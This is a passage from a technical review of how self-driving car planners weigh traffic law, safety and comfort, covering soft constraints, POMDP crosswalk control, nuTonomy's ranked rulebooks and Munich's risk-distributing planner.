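Here e(i) is the predicted distance from the desired path at moment i, and δ is the steering angle. A larger C₂ makes the steering gentler but lets the car drift further from the path.

A planner can treat obstacles and lane lines as constraints on where the car may go. If the gap between the obstruction and the line is narrower than the car, the car cannot pass without breaking a constraint. With a soft constraint, the car still has an option even when it can't stop in time. The software adds a slack variable s, which measures how far the car strays over the line, and minimises J + W·s instead of the cost J alone. W is a weight like any other, though designers usually make it large.

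### What the car did

With the line as a hard constraint, the car had to stop behind the obstacle. A softer setting let it cross the line and pass as close to the obstacle as possible to keep the violation small. Thornton called the close pass "very uncomfortable for the occupant in the passenger seat" in New Atlas' *Should autonomous vehicles be programmed to break the law?* If the opposite lane was clear, the car could instead move well into it and leave more room around the obstacle.

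HeraldNet's *What are the ‘ethics’ of self-driving cars?* describes a run that went less smoothly, which a reporter saw. Sawhorses and traffic cones represented a crew working over a manhole. The car veered at the last moment, compromised between staying in its lane and crossing the line, and nearly hit the cones.

A weighted sum can easily produce that kind of driving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car has to go 0.5 metres over the line just to avoid touching the cones, and that its designers would like a clearance of 1 metre. With a clearance of c metres, the car is 0.5 + c metres over the line and 1 − c metres short of the preferred gap. If the planner squares both and adds them, the cost is

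a·(0.5 + c)² + b·(1 − c)²

| Weights | Clearance with the lowest cost (m) | Distance over the line (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance counts nine times as much (b = 9a) | 0.85 | 1.35 |
| Equal (a = b) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| The line counts nine times as much (a = 9b) | 0 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the formula alone would put the car 35 centimetres into the cones, and only a separate constraint against collisions keeps it out. Equal weights put the car three-quarters of a metre beyond where the law allows, yet leave the road crew just 25 centimetres of clearance. Most human drivers would either wait or cross far enough to leave the crew plenty of room.

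Gerdes and Thornton also simulated an obstacle that blocked the whole lane on a road with a shoulder. With hard constraints on both edges of the lane, the car stopped and stayed there, adding to the obstruction for traffic behind. With soft constraints, the car overtook on the left where the weight on the centre line was low, or used the shoulder where the other lane was too hazardous. They suggest setting the centre line's weight by location, low in a passing zone and much higher where the car can't see oncoming traffic, which means that no single weight is correct even for one car in one country.

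### Duties, consequences and virtues

Gerdes and Thornton relate these design choices to three traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, corresponds to minimising a cost function. Deontology, which holds that people have duties regardless of the results, corresponds to hard constraints. The Stanford group used virtue ethics, which asks what a person of good character would do, to guide the relative weights. An automated taxi might put more weight on comfort, as a good chauffeur would, and an automated ambulance might leave wider margins around people, in keeping with the medical principle of doing no harm.

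The mapping is useful because it makes the designer ask whether to allow a trade-off at all. Collisions with pedestrians and abrupt steering both have costs, but nobody wants a car that weighs one against the other. Weighting the collision a million times more heavily is a clumsy way to prevent this, and weights that differ by orders of magnitude can make the optimiser produce erratic or extreme commands. Gerdes and Thornton prefer a constraint. They give first priority to avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, then with vehicles, then with objects, and they rank traffic law below all three, an approach close to nuTonomy's rulebooks.

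Gerdes and Thornton rank collisions rather than injuries. A car that minimised expected injury might hit a motorcyclist with a helmet to avoid one without, which would penalise people for protecting themselves. They take this example from the engineer Noah Goodall. Such a car would also need far more information about the people around it than its sensors can supply. The drawback of the simpler rule is that the car may do heavy damage to property to spare a pedestrian a bruise, which Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept.

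Elsewhere the mapping mostly renames the choice. A soft constraint is supposed to work as a duty until the car has no lawful option, but if its weight is finite, the car will violate it whenever the benefit is large enough. In the van example, any penalty above 11.25 per second kept the car behind the line. If the van's driver is away for ten minutes instead of one, the threshold rises to 146.25, so a penalty of 12, which had looked like a duty, no longer keeps the car behind the line.

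The philosophy also doesn't determine which rules are duties, since a designer can code the same double yellow line as a cost or as a constraint. Virtue ethics suggests that an ambulance should leave more room than a taxi, but not how much more. On the obstructed road, the extra room would also take the ambulance further over the line, so the designer has to weigh caution against obeying the law. Gerdes and Thornton hope the mapping will let programmers, regulators and road users discuss priorities openly, but they say that finding a reasonable set of costs and constraints needs further work.

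### The hidden pedestrian

For a second problem, the group used value sensitive design, a method of analysing a technology through the human values it affects. Designers list the stakeholders, meaning everyone the technology affects directly or indirectly, then work out what each group values and where those values conflict. They turn the results into engineering requirements, build something, test it and revise it.

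In *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018), Thornton, Lewis and colleagues applied a modified version of value sensitive design to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing with a blocked view. They started from safety, legality and mobility, the values by which they expected the public to judge the car. In *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections* (2019), Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues extended Thornton's specifications and named the stakeholders as the car's occupants, pedestrians and other vehicles.

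The speed controller is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of possible states, actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. Solving it produces a policy, which gives the action with the highest expected total reward in each state. In a POMDP, the software can't observe the state directly. It keeps a belief b, which assigns a probability to each state, and updates it after each action a and observation o:

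b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

T is the probability of moving from state s to state s′, O is the probability of the observation in the new state, and ∝ means the software rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the belief that somebody is crossing starts at 50 per cent, and the cameras would miss a person behind the parked vehicle 70 per cent of the time but never report one who isn't there. Seeing nobody then lowers the belief only to about 41 per cent, so there is still a reason to slow down.

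Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, simulated a controller of this type. The state consisted of the car's speed, its position along a 60-metre path and whether a pedestrian was crossing. The actions were eleven speed settings, from zero to 100 per cent of the desired speed. The rewards were:

- +100 for reaching the end of the path;
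- −50 for failing to yield to a pedestrian;
- −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when the car could not see a pedestrian crossing.

The reward function assigns one number each to mobility, legality and caution, and the penalty for failing to yield is half the reward for finishing the path. There is no separate penalty for hitting someone, so the penalty for not yielding has to account for both the legal duty to yield and the person's safety. Thornton explains the purpose of each reward but does not derive its size.

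In the test with a hidden pedestrian, a simple comparison rule slowed the car in proportion to how much of the road was hidden, but the car then sped up and narrowly missed the pedestrian. The POMDP slowed the car to about 2 m/s. At that speed, the steering controller planned only a short distance ahead and found no way around the parked vehicle, so the car got stuck behind it. Thornton judged this too conservative and proposed improving the model of what the sensors would detect. Changing the three rewards might not have helped, because much of the problem came from the steering controller.

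Thornton's thesis presents two design iterations. Both are POMDPs, and the group tested both on a vehicle on a closed course. The first, which Thornton, Lewis and colleagues also published separately, dealt with the hidden crossing. Kapania and colleagues describe a model from the thesis that is probably the second, since its state has no variable for a blocked view. Compared with the simulation, it adds the pedestrian's posture (distracted, walking or stopped) and the car's previous acceleration, and it chooses an acceleration instead of a speed setting. Its reward also follows the list of values more closely:

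r = g_legality + g_safety + g_efficient + g_smooth

The first two terms encourage the car to stop when a pedestrian is in the crossing, and the third rewards speed when nobody is there. The last, a new smoothness term, accounts for passengers' comfort by discouraging abrupt changes in acceleration. The formula still has no term for pedestrians' time, so letting someone at the kerb go first does not improve the car's score.

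Kapania and colleagues compared their version of this POMDP, with posture fixed at "stopped", with a controller that switches between driving on, yielding, braking hard and speeding up. Each kept a safe distance from the pedestrian in 750 simulated crossings. The POMDP braked earlier and more gently, but it also slowed for people who were waiting for the car to pass, because they might step out. Whether this extra slowing is desirable depends on how the passengers' time is weighed against the pedestrians'.

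The rule-based controller handles differences in local law easily. Nine American states and the District of Columbia require drivers to stop for a pedestrian in an unsignalled crossing, while another nineteen require them only to yield. In California, the car has to consider a pedestrian anywhere in the crossing, and in Louisiana only one on its own half of the road. The designers represent that difference with one number, the point where the relevant part of the crossing ends. This works because legislators have written the rule down, but nobody has specified the value of a pedestrian's wait.

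Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, tested whether people in the industry could use value sensitive design themselves. Sixteen participants, mostly engineers, spent four hours on a problem in which a car is travelling at 25 mph, 100 feet from a crossing, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20 per cent chance of stepping out. At the comfortable braking rate of 2 m/s² that Kapania and colleagues use, the car needs about 31 metres to stop, slightly more than the 100 feet (30.5 metres) available. It must therefore either brake at once, probably unnecessarily, or risk having to brake hard later.

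Participants listed stakeholders, chose three to five to study, and looked for conflicts between them, such as the pedestrian's mobility against the passenger's. They could then try to remove the conflict (by adding a footbridge, for example), find a compromise or favour one side. They liked the method and listed many more stakeholders than before, but one complained that there was "no logical process to narrow down the stakeholders". The study had no comparison group, and it measured participants' opinions of the method rather than how a resulting car would drive. The method is good at finding people whom a cost function has left out, but it doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

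### Should breaking the law have a price?

Both Stanford problems raise the question of whether legality should be a weighted term. Gerdes and Thornton argued in 2016 that it should, because drivers already treat many traffic laws as flexible. People roll through stop signs, drive a few miles an hour over the limit and cross a double yellow line to get around a double-parked vehicle. They weigh the time saved against the chance and cost of a ticket. Google's early self-driving cars had trouble at four-way stops because they waited for other drivers to stop completely. A fleet that followed every rule strictly could slow traffic and lose public support, so Gerdes and Thornton proposed treating collision avoidance as a constraint and traffic laws as costs.

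That people drive this way isn't yet a reason for machines to do the same. The objection is that a weight turns an occasional human lapse into a policy. A driver who crosses the line around a van decides once, for one road, and can be fined for it, while a designer who sets the weight decides in advance for every car that runs the software. In the van example, passing carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of a collision. A driver who met one such van a week would take about 1,900 years to pass 100,000 of them, while 10,000 automated cars meeting vans at the same rate would together take ten weeks. The passengers save time, and people in the oncoming lane bear part of the risk without having agreed to it. Gerdes and Thornton themselves found the idea of a car programmed to bend the law "somewhat unsettling".

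One reply is that a hard constraint is also a policy that somebody has to choose in advance. It makes every car in the fleet stop behind every van, which affects the traffic behind them. An explicit weight at least allows regulators and the public to examine the choice, which they can't do with a driver's habits. This is a good answer to the complaint that the decision is made in advance, but a weaker one to the complaint about who makes it. Most published work leaves the weights out, as Althoff and colleagues noted, and a company that keeps its weights private has decided, without asking anyone, how heavily its planner penalizes breaking the law.

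Regulators could decide for themselves how far automated cars may exceed the posted speed limit. MTLR's *My Car Broke the Law* (2018) discusses a proposal from Britain's Law Commission to set this at about the margin that police already tolerate, 10 per cent plus 2 mph. That would allow 35 mph in a 30 mph zone.

Gerdes later took a stricter position. In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel et al., 2022), he and his colleagues observe that mobility, safety and the traffic code conflict only in exceptional situations. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), he said that automated vehicles should obey traffic law except when they must break it to avoid a collision, and that other drivers' speeding gives a car no legal basis to speed. On this view, a car may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a cyclist if there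 is no oncoming traffic. Read literally, the principle would also make a car wait behind a parked van, since the car can avoid a collision by stopping.

The remaining option for getting past the van is to change the law. Gerdes had earlier told HeraldNet that traffic codes should reflect actual behaviour, so that programmers don't have to choose between what is safe and what is legal. An Australian rule, which a reader quoted in a comment on New Atlas' article, already lets drivers cross the lines around a painted traffic island to avoid an obstruction. Drivers must have a clear view of approaching traffic, and crossing must be safe and "necessary and reasonable". Such a rule makes the manoeuvre legal, but a programmer still has to decide how many seconds of waiting make it reasonable.

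## nuTonomy's rulebooks: ranking rules instead of weighing them

A programmer may be able to say whether avoiding a wait matters more than not crossing a line, even without being able to say how many seconds of waiting justify crossing it. The self-driving company nuTonomy, part of the car-parts maker Aptiv, used rankings of this kind to specify how its cars should behave. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the method with simplified examples.

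In a rulebook, a rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, meaning the movements of the car and everyone around it, and returns a number for how badly that outcome violates the rule. In symbols, r: Ξ → [0, ∞), where Ξ is the set of outcomes and r(x) = 0 means outcome x complies fully.

Censi and colleagues pay particular attention to cases where the car has to break a rule. If a speed-limit rule gave all speeding a violation score of 1, a car already over the limit would not improve its score by speeding less. They suggest measuring the time spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For a collision with a person, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person's body, so that the planner still slows the car when it can't avoid the impact. A rulebook doesn't classify any outcome as infeasible, so the planner always has a least bad trajectory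 to choose.

A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial ranking, which mathematicians call a preorder. For any two rules, the designer can rank one above the other, declare them equal or leave them unranked. The ranking of rules then produces a ranking of outcomes:

x ≲ y if, for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a higher-ranked rule r′ with r′(x) < r′(y)

Here x ≲ y means x is at least as good as y. For this to hold, x may do worse than y on a rule only if it does better on a more important one, and the sizes of the differences don't matter. When the rules form a single list with no ties or gaps, this is strict priority.

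### Four ways past an obstacle

In the main example, an obstacle stands in the car's lane and the planner has four trajectories. Trajectory a leads up to the obstacle and stops there. Trajectory b squeezes past inside the lane. Trajectories c and d cross the lane boundary and leave more room, d by a longer path. Censi and colleagues apply four rules, three of which they simplify to 0 (kept) or 1 (broken):

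| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockage: don't get stuck | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lane keeping: don't cross the boundary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance: stay at least C₀ from the obstacle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Path length | shortest | second | third | longest |

The first rulebook ranks avoiding blockage highest and minimizing path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, unranked relative to each other. Every trajectory that gets past the obstacle beats trajectory a, which is shorter but gets stuck. Trajectory c beats d because it is shorter and the two are otherwise equal.

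Trajectories b and c can't be compared. Trajectory b does worse on clearance, and c does worse on lane keeping. Blockage is the only rule ranked above either of these, and the two trajectories tie on it, so neither is at least as good as the other. The same argument applies to b and d.

To choose, someone has to rank the two middle rules. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks above lane keeping, it is c, d, b, a. Censi and colleagues ran both versions on their test platform, a Renault Zoe, with clearance measured in metres. The planner kept the car inside its lane and close to a stationary vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and crossed the boundary to leave enough room when clearance did.

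Ranking removes one of the faults seen at Stanford, where the car compromised between staying behind the line and keeping clear of the traffic cones. With the invented numbers from that case, a car that ranks clearance first leaves the full metre its designers wanted, instead of the 25 centimetres equal weights produced, and goes 1.5 metres over the line. If lane keeping ranks above even getting past the blockage, the car waits. A sensible driver might do either.

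### Refining a rulebook

Censi and colleagues allow three operations for turning a partial rulebook into one that a planner can use:

- Priority refinement ranks two rules that had no order between them, as in the example.
- Augmentation adds a new rule below all the existing ones.
- Aggregation merges rules of equal rank into one.

They prove that if outcome x was strictly better than outcome y before any of these operations, it still is afterwards. A regulator could therefore issue a partial rulebook and let manufacturers complete it, knowing that no permitted addition would reverse an existing preference. A new rule has to go at the bottom of the ranking because anywhere else it could overturn a comparison that the rules below it used to decide.

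Aggregating rules brings weights back. Ranking lane keeping and clearance equally doesn't make b comparable with c, because each does worse than the other on one of the two rules. The designer has to merge the rules, for instance into lane keeping + k × clearance, where k is a positive number that sets the trade-off rate between them, just as a weight does. Trajectory b then scores k and trajectory c scores 1, so the planner prefers b if k is below 1 and c if k is above 1.

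nuTonomy's planner used such a number. In one test, a stationary vehicle kept the car from changing lanes at the proper distance before a junction. One rule penalised changing lanes too near the junction, another penalised sharp turning, and the designers merged the two. The path changed with the constant they chose, and they don't say how to choose it. Trade-offs can also sit inside a single rule. Multiplying time above the speed limit by the excess, for example, makes ten seconds at 5 km/h over as bad as five seconds at 10 km/h over.

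### One base rulebook, many regions

Traffic laws are similar enough across countries that each country doesn't need an entirely new rulebook. Censi and colleagues propose an "international rulebook" of rules that hold everywhere, to which each region adds its own, such as which side of the road to drive on. They want national or global regulation to set the important priorities on safety and liability after public debate, because "it should not be up to engineers" to choose them. Manufacturers would set the remaining priorities.

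The production code at nuTonomy had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, arranged in about a dozen ranked groups. Ranking 12 groups instead of 200 separate rules reduces the number of pairs to compare from 19,900 to 66.

The theorem that protects the base rulebook also means that a region can fill gaps in it but can't reverse a ranking. A region's own laws have to rank below every rule already there, so they will rank below comfort unless the region adds them before a manufacturer adds comfort. If two countries rank lane keeping and clearance differently, the base rulebook has to leave that pair unranked, and the more countries disagree, the fewer rankings it can contain. The plan also assumes that someone can write a region's customs down as rules, which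 may be the harder part.

Censi and colleagues suggest learning the values for some driving customs from local driving instead of setting them by hand. Their example is C₀, the minimum clearance from an obstacle. Learning C₀ would let the car pass parked vehicles as closely as local drivers do. The researchers argue that even malicious data couldn't compromise safety, because the safety rules rank above clearance.

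The ranking guarantees that no learned clearance can make the planner choose a predicted collision over a collision-free path. It gives less protection against a pass that makes a collision more likely. If no contact is predicted, the collision rule returns zero for a gap of 20 centimetres and for a gap of a metre, so the planner chooses between them by the learned clearance. If C₀ were learned from drivers who pass too closely, the planner would copy their habit, as it would with learned weights.

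### Collisions ranked by fault

Censi and colleagues also use ranking to deal with blame. They replace the single collision rule with two, one for collisions that are the car's fault and a lower-ranked one for collisions that a third party causes.

In their test, the planner received false input showing two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed nearly 13 metres to stop, more than it had even if the vehicles had been stationary. Each collision rule measured the expected speed at impact. With one collision rule, the planner swerved into the opposite lane because the longer path gave it more distance to brake. With two collision rules, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic.

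They say this fully captures responsibility-sensitive safety, a model that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed in 2017. The model sets formal requirements, such as minimum following distances, meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash, though other drivers may still crash into it. A rulebook needs an outside test of this kind because its ranking assumes that fault has already been determined.

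Ranking collisions by fault spares a driver who was in the correct lane, which seems fair, but in the test it led to a faster impact. Strict priority sets no limit on how much faster, because any collision that is the car's fault counts as worse than any collision that isn't, regardless of severity. If the ranking applied to everyone on the road, the car would hit a pedestrian who stepped out wrongly rather than scrape an oncoming van. Designers can prevent this by placing a rule on harm to people above the fault rule, and the illustrative ranking for an automated taxi does put human safety at the top. Fault then only decides between options that rank equally on the higher rules. That is a narrower role than it has in a planner from Munich, which gives less weight to a person's risk when that person is responsible for it.

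### What strict priority demands

Whether a ranking differs from a set of weights depends on how finely the rules measure violations. Suppose three rules each return a whole number from 0 to 9, and the weights are 100, 10 and 1. An outcome with violations of 1, 9 and 9 has a total of 199, and one with 2, 0 and 0 has a total of 200. The first wins, as it would under strict priority, because the two lower rules can add at most 99, which is less than one step on the top rule. These weights always order outcomes the same way the ranking does.

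Ranking and weighting stop agreeing when violations vary continuously. If two rules can each return any number from 0 to 9, and two outcomes differ by 0.001 on the top rule, that rule's weight must be more than 9,000 times the lower rule's to guarantee that the top rule decides. If they differ by a millionth, it must be more than 9 million times as large. The difference can always be smaller, so no finite weights work for every pair. A fixed list of candidates has a smallest nonzero difference, so large enough weights exist for that list, but they may fail on the next one.

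Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, note that in general no formula giving each outcome a single score can reproduce a strict priority order when violations are measured on a continuous scale. Each possible value of the top rule's violation would need its own range of scores to hold all the values of the lower rule's violation, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would then contain a fraction that no other range contains, which is impossible because the top rule's violation can take more values than there are fractions.

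So strict priority can express preferences that no cost function can, though it is less clear that anyone holds such preferences. Halder and colleagues compare two outcomes, one with violations of 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the lower rule, the other with 3.006 and 2. The first wins because its top-rule violation is 0.001 smaller, even though its lower-rule violation is 98 larger. In the overtaking test, if clearance ranks first and is still below C₀, gaining another millimetre of clearance would justify going any distance over the line.

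The problem would be even worse if the top rule measured the probability of a collision, because two trajectories would almost never tie exactly. The planner would always choose the one with the lower probability, however small the difference, and the rules about law, delay and comfort would almost never affect the decision.

### Rounding the violations

Halder and colleagues restore the ties by dividing the range of possible violations of each rule into intervals and treating all violations within an interval as equal. For example, exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h might count the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as worse.

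Halder and colleagues use this for minimum-violation planning. When no trajectory can keep every rule, the planner looks for the one that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. In their system, an ordinary planner first tries to satisfy every rule, and a second program may try to repair its plan. The minimum-violation planner takes over only if both fail. Because its plans break rules deliberately, the researchers want an operator or an automatic check to approve them, with a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in case of refusal.

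In nuTonomy's example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in the lane third. These rules have 1, 6 and 3 levels of violation above zero, respectively. The best trajectory passes the vehicle and returns to the lane, with violation levels of 0, 1 and 1 in the same order. Waiting behind the vehicle would satisfy the lane rule but violate the progress rule much more.

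Once the violations are whole numbers, one weighted score can reproduce the ranking. Weights of 100, 10 and 1 do this, though 32, 4 and 1 would be enough here. The weights follow from the ranking and the number of levels, so the designer doesn't have to tune them. The planner can then use ordinary software for minimising a single cost.

The designer must choose the edges of the intervals. A tiny difference between two violations can decide the outcome only when they fall on opposite sides of an edge. The edges also determine when a lower-ranked rule affects the choice. If the intervals for collision risk were wide, the planner could choose between trajectories based on comfort even when one was noticeably more dangerous. The designer therefore has to decide how much risk is negligible instead of how to set the weights.

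### Ranking plans before the outcome is known

The 2019 definition compares outcomes, and a planner has to choose before it knows which outcome will follow. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, points out that the original rulebooks can only judge driving afterwards, when everyone's movements are known. Wongpiromsarn, who was also one of the designers of the original method, gives each rule a risk measure ρ, which condenses the possible violations into one number, and a threshold γ. The rule then judges a trajectory τ by the excess:

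r_risk(τ) = max(ρ(r_τ) − γ, 0)

Here r_τ is the uncertain violation that τ would cause. Every trajectory at or below the threshold scores zero, so lower-ranked rules can break the tie. Above the threshold, a smaller excess is better. The prediction can also depend on the car's own movement. For example, a pedestrian is more likely to cross in front of a car that slows down.

The choice of risk measure can change the verdict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manoeuvre has 100 equally likely outcomes: 95 without a collision, four with an impact at 2 m/s and one at 10 m/s. The threshold is 1 m/s.

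| Risk measure | Risk (m/s) | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value: average over all outcomes | 0.18 | yes |
| Value at risk: the level that 95 per cent of outcomes don't exceed | 0 | yes |
| Conditional value at risk: average of the worst 5 per cent | 3.6 | no |
| Worst case | 10 | no |

Wongpiromsarn lets the designer pick a different measure for each rule and proves that the resulting ranking never contains a cycle in which A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. The proof holds for all four measures, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. It also doesn't determine the threshold, which is the same kind of number as the risk tolerance in a hard constraint.

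*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) presents a method for finding the best policy under such a rulebook. The method divides the space of possible policies into boxes and evaluates the policy at the centre of each. It then bounds the risk in the rest of the box, using a known limit on how fast risk can change between similar policies. It discards boxes that can't contain the best policy for the top rule, then moves to the next rule. If time runs out, it returns a policy with a guaranteed limit on how far it may be from the best. One test was a simulated motorway merge with rules for collision, rear braking, headway and comfort.

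### Planning in real time

Ranked rules are harder to compute with than a weighted sum. In the worst case, a planner with N pass-or-fail rules might have to solve 2ᴺ optimisation problems, one for each combination of rules kept and broken. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) simplified the task by having the car track a path given in advance. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) applies partly ranked rules to graph search, where each path counts as an outcome.

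Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, made a ranked list fast enough for driving by converting it into one reward. Each of their rules is either kept or broken. The reward for N rules is

R = Σᵢ aᴺ⁻ⁱ⁺¹ · step(ρᵢ) + (1/N) · Σᵢ ρᵢ

where ρᵢ is the margin by which the trajectory keeps or breaks rule i, and step(ρᵢ) is 1 if it keeps the rule and 0 if it doesn't. With a = 2.01, the weights on six rules are roughly 66, 33, 16, 8, 4 and 2. Each is larger than all the lower ones together, so keeping a more important rule always earns more than keeping every rule below it. The last part of the formula, which is the average margin, separates trajectories that keep the same rules.

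Their planner scored 7,776 rough trajectories in less than 0.04 seconds and then refined the best one. A full cycle took about 0.1 seconds. In simulations where the car approached a stationary vehicle too fast to stop, it changed lanes if there was a gap and otherwise used the shoulder, crossing a solid line to do so. When it was going slowly enough to stop, it stopped. The same settings produced all three decisions, whereas Halder and colleagues consider the weights in ordinary weighted sums highly dependent on the situation.

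The planner gains this speed by giving up detail. Because the rules are pass-or-fail, a wheel 1 centimetre over the line counts the same as a whole car over it, except in the small average term. That term adds up unrelated margins with equal weight, so it sets trade-off rates that nobody chose deliberately. Veer and colleagues also gave the planner the other vehicles' future movements and left uncertain predictions for later work.

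### Rankings compared with people's judgments

A ranking is easier to explain than a set of weights, but people may not agree with the driving it produces. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested this at Motional, nuTonomy's successor, in *The Reasonable Crowd*. Sixty-five online workers with North American driving experience watched pairs of simulated videos in which a car handled the same situation in two ways, and said which driving was more reasonable. The study covered 1,682 pairs from 92 situations. Experts had written a 14-rule rulebook without seeing the workers' answers.

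The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked. On the rest, it agreed with the crowd's overall preference 78.9 per cent of the time. Perfect agreement was unlikely, since the median worker agreed with the crowd's preference 84.1 per cent of the time.

Helou and colleagues also fitted a weighted sum of the same 14 violations to the workers' answers. It reached 79.1 per cent on pairs not used in the fitting. The rulebook reached 78.4 per cent on all pairs when a small decision tree, trained on the answers, decided those the rulebook left unranked. The difference is well within the variation between test runs, so the ranking did about as well as the fitted weights.

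The fitted weights and the rulebook disagreed, however, when the choice was between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle. The weights favoured hitting the pedestrian, while 29 of 34 workers chose the vehicle. The rulebook agreed with the workers because its experts had put pedestrians first. Some of the videos didn't show clearly whether a collision had happened, which may have skewed the fitted weights but didn't affect the ranking.

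Another pair of videos showed the weakness of strict priority. In one, the car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. In the other, it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook put staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, so it ranked the close pass as better, and all 14 workers disagreed. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule when it is below a threshold learned from data. That would fix this case, but the threshold would be fitted to people's opinions.

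The study had no traffic lights or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car. None of the 14 rules concerned progress or comfort, so the study couldn't test the choice a driver faces behind the stopped van, between breaking a rule and waiting a minute.

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) used the same judgments to test 19 rules sorted into ranked groups. Without progress and comfort, which the data couldn't cover, their rulebook agreed with the crowd 80.9 per cent of the time. Agreement rose to 86 per cent when they let the ranking of the groups below the safety-critical rules vary by situation. Part of that gain is to be expected because they chose each ranking to fit the judgments, but some of the changes make sense on their own. In one scene, several pedestrians walked up close to the car. The standard ranking favoured swerving to restore the clearance,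 but most workers wanted the car to stay on a predictable course because the pedestrians had caused the problem.

The wording of a rule mattered as well as its rank. Chang and colleagues changed the test for driving on the correct side of the road so that only the car's centre, instead of its whole outline, had to be on that side. The ranking stayed the same, but the preferred trajectory changed in 69 pairs, and a different rule decided the result in 171 pairs.

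## Munich's ethical planner: dividing risk among road users

nuTonomy's rulebooks rank a collision with a person above one with an object, but most of a planner's choices concern people it will never hit. A car driving between a lorry and a cyclist has to choose its position in the lane. Moving towards the cyclist raises the cyclist's risk of a severe injury. Moving towards the lorry raises the risk to the car's own passengers, because the lighter vehicle fares worse in a collision. Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses this example to explain that every choice of trajectory divides risk among people, whether or not the designers intended it.

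*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner from the Technical University of Munich whose cost function explicitly divides risk among road users. The paper starts from the ethics of risk, which concerns who may expose whom to how much danger. Much of the earlier debate was about whom a car should hit when it can't avoid a crash. A theory of risk also covers encounters with a lorry or a cyclist in which a crash is unlikely and the car can only estimate probabilities.

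The Munich group worried that manufacturers would otherwise favour their customers. They cited research in which passengers had an incentive to choose cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others. A planner built to satisfy that preference would shift risk onto people outside the car.

In 2020 an expert group of the European Commission published 20 recommendations on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles. As Geisslinger and colleagues report them, the recommendations treat crash dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management and call for shared ethical principles to guide it. The expert group also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected to a similar level as other road users, and favoured a "culture of responsibility". The recommendations set out principles without numbers, so the Munich planner's designers had to choose the formulas.

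### From a trajectory to a set of risks

The planner generates candidate trajectories and calculates the risk each one poses to every road user. It then sorts the candidates into categories by acceptability, calculates a cost for those in the best category available, and follows the one with the lowest cost. The candidates differ in their sideways position and speed at the end of a two-second horizon. Geisslinger found little benefit in looking further ahead, but overtaking a cyclist usually takes longer than two seconds, so the planner evaluates such a manoeuvre one part at a time.

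Each risk combines a collision probability with an estimate of harm. To estimate the probability, a neural network predicts each road user's position from up to two seconds of their past movement, the movement of others nearby and an image of the road layout. For every tenth of a second ahead, it outputs a most likely position and a bell-shaped probability distribution around it. The planner adds up the probability that falls inside the car's planned outline. This calculation leaves out other sources of error, such as a sensor misjudging where a cyclist is now.

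The quality of these predictions limits the accuracy of the planner's risk estimates. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, used the same network and found that it often made physically impossible predictions, which were overconfident for the first moments ahead. They replaced those predictions with an assumption of constant speed and turning rate. An overconfident prediction puts almost no probability on a sudden swerve, so the planner would treat a narrow pass as nearly free of risk.

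The harm model starts with the change in speed that a collision would force on each party. For road user A in a collision with B,

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. If a 1,500 kg car hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian at 10 m/s, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 9.5 m/s and the car's by about 0.5 m/s. A logistic curve, which rises in an S shape from 0 to 1, converts the change into harm:

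H = 1 / (1 + exp(c₀ − c₁·Δv − c_area))

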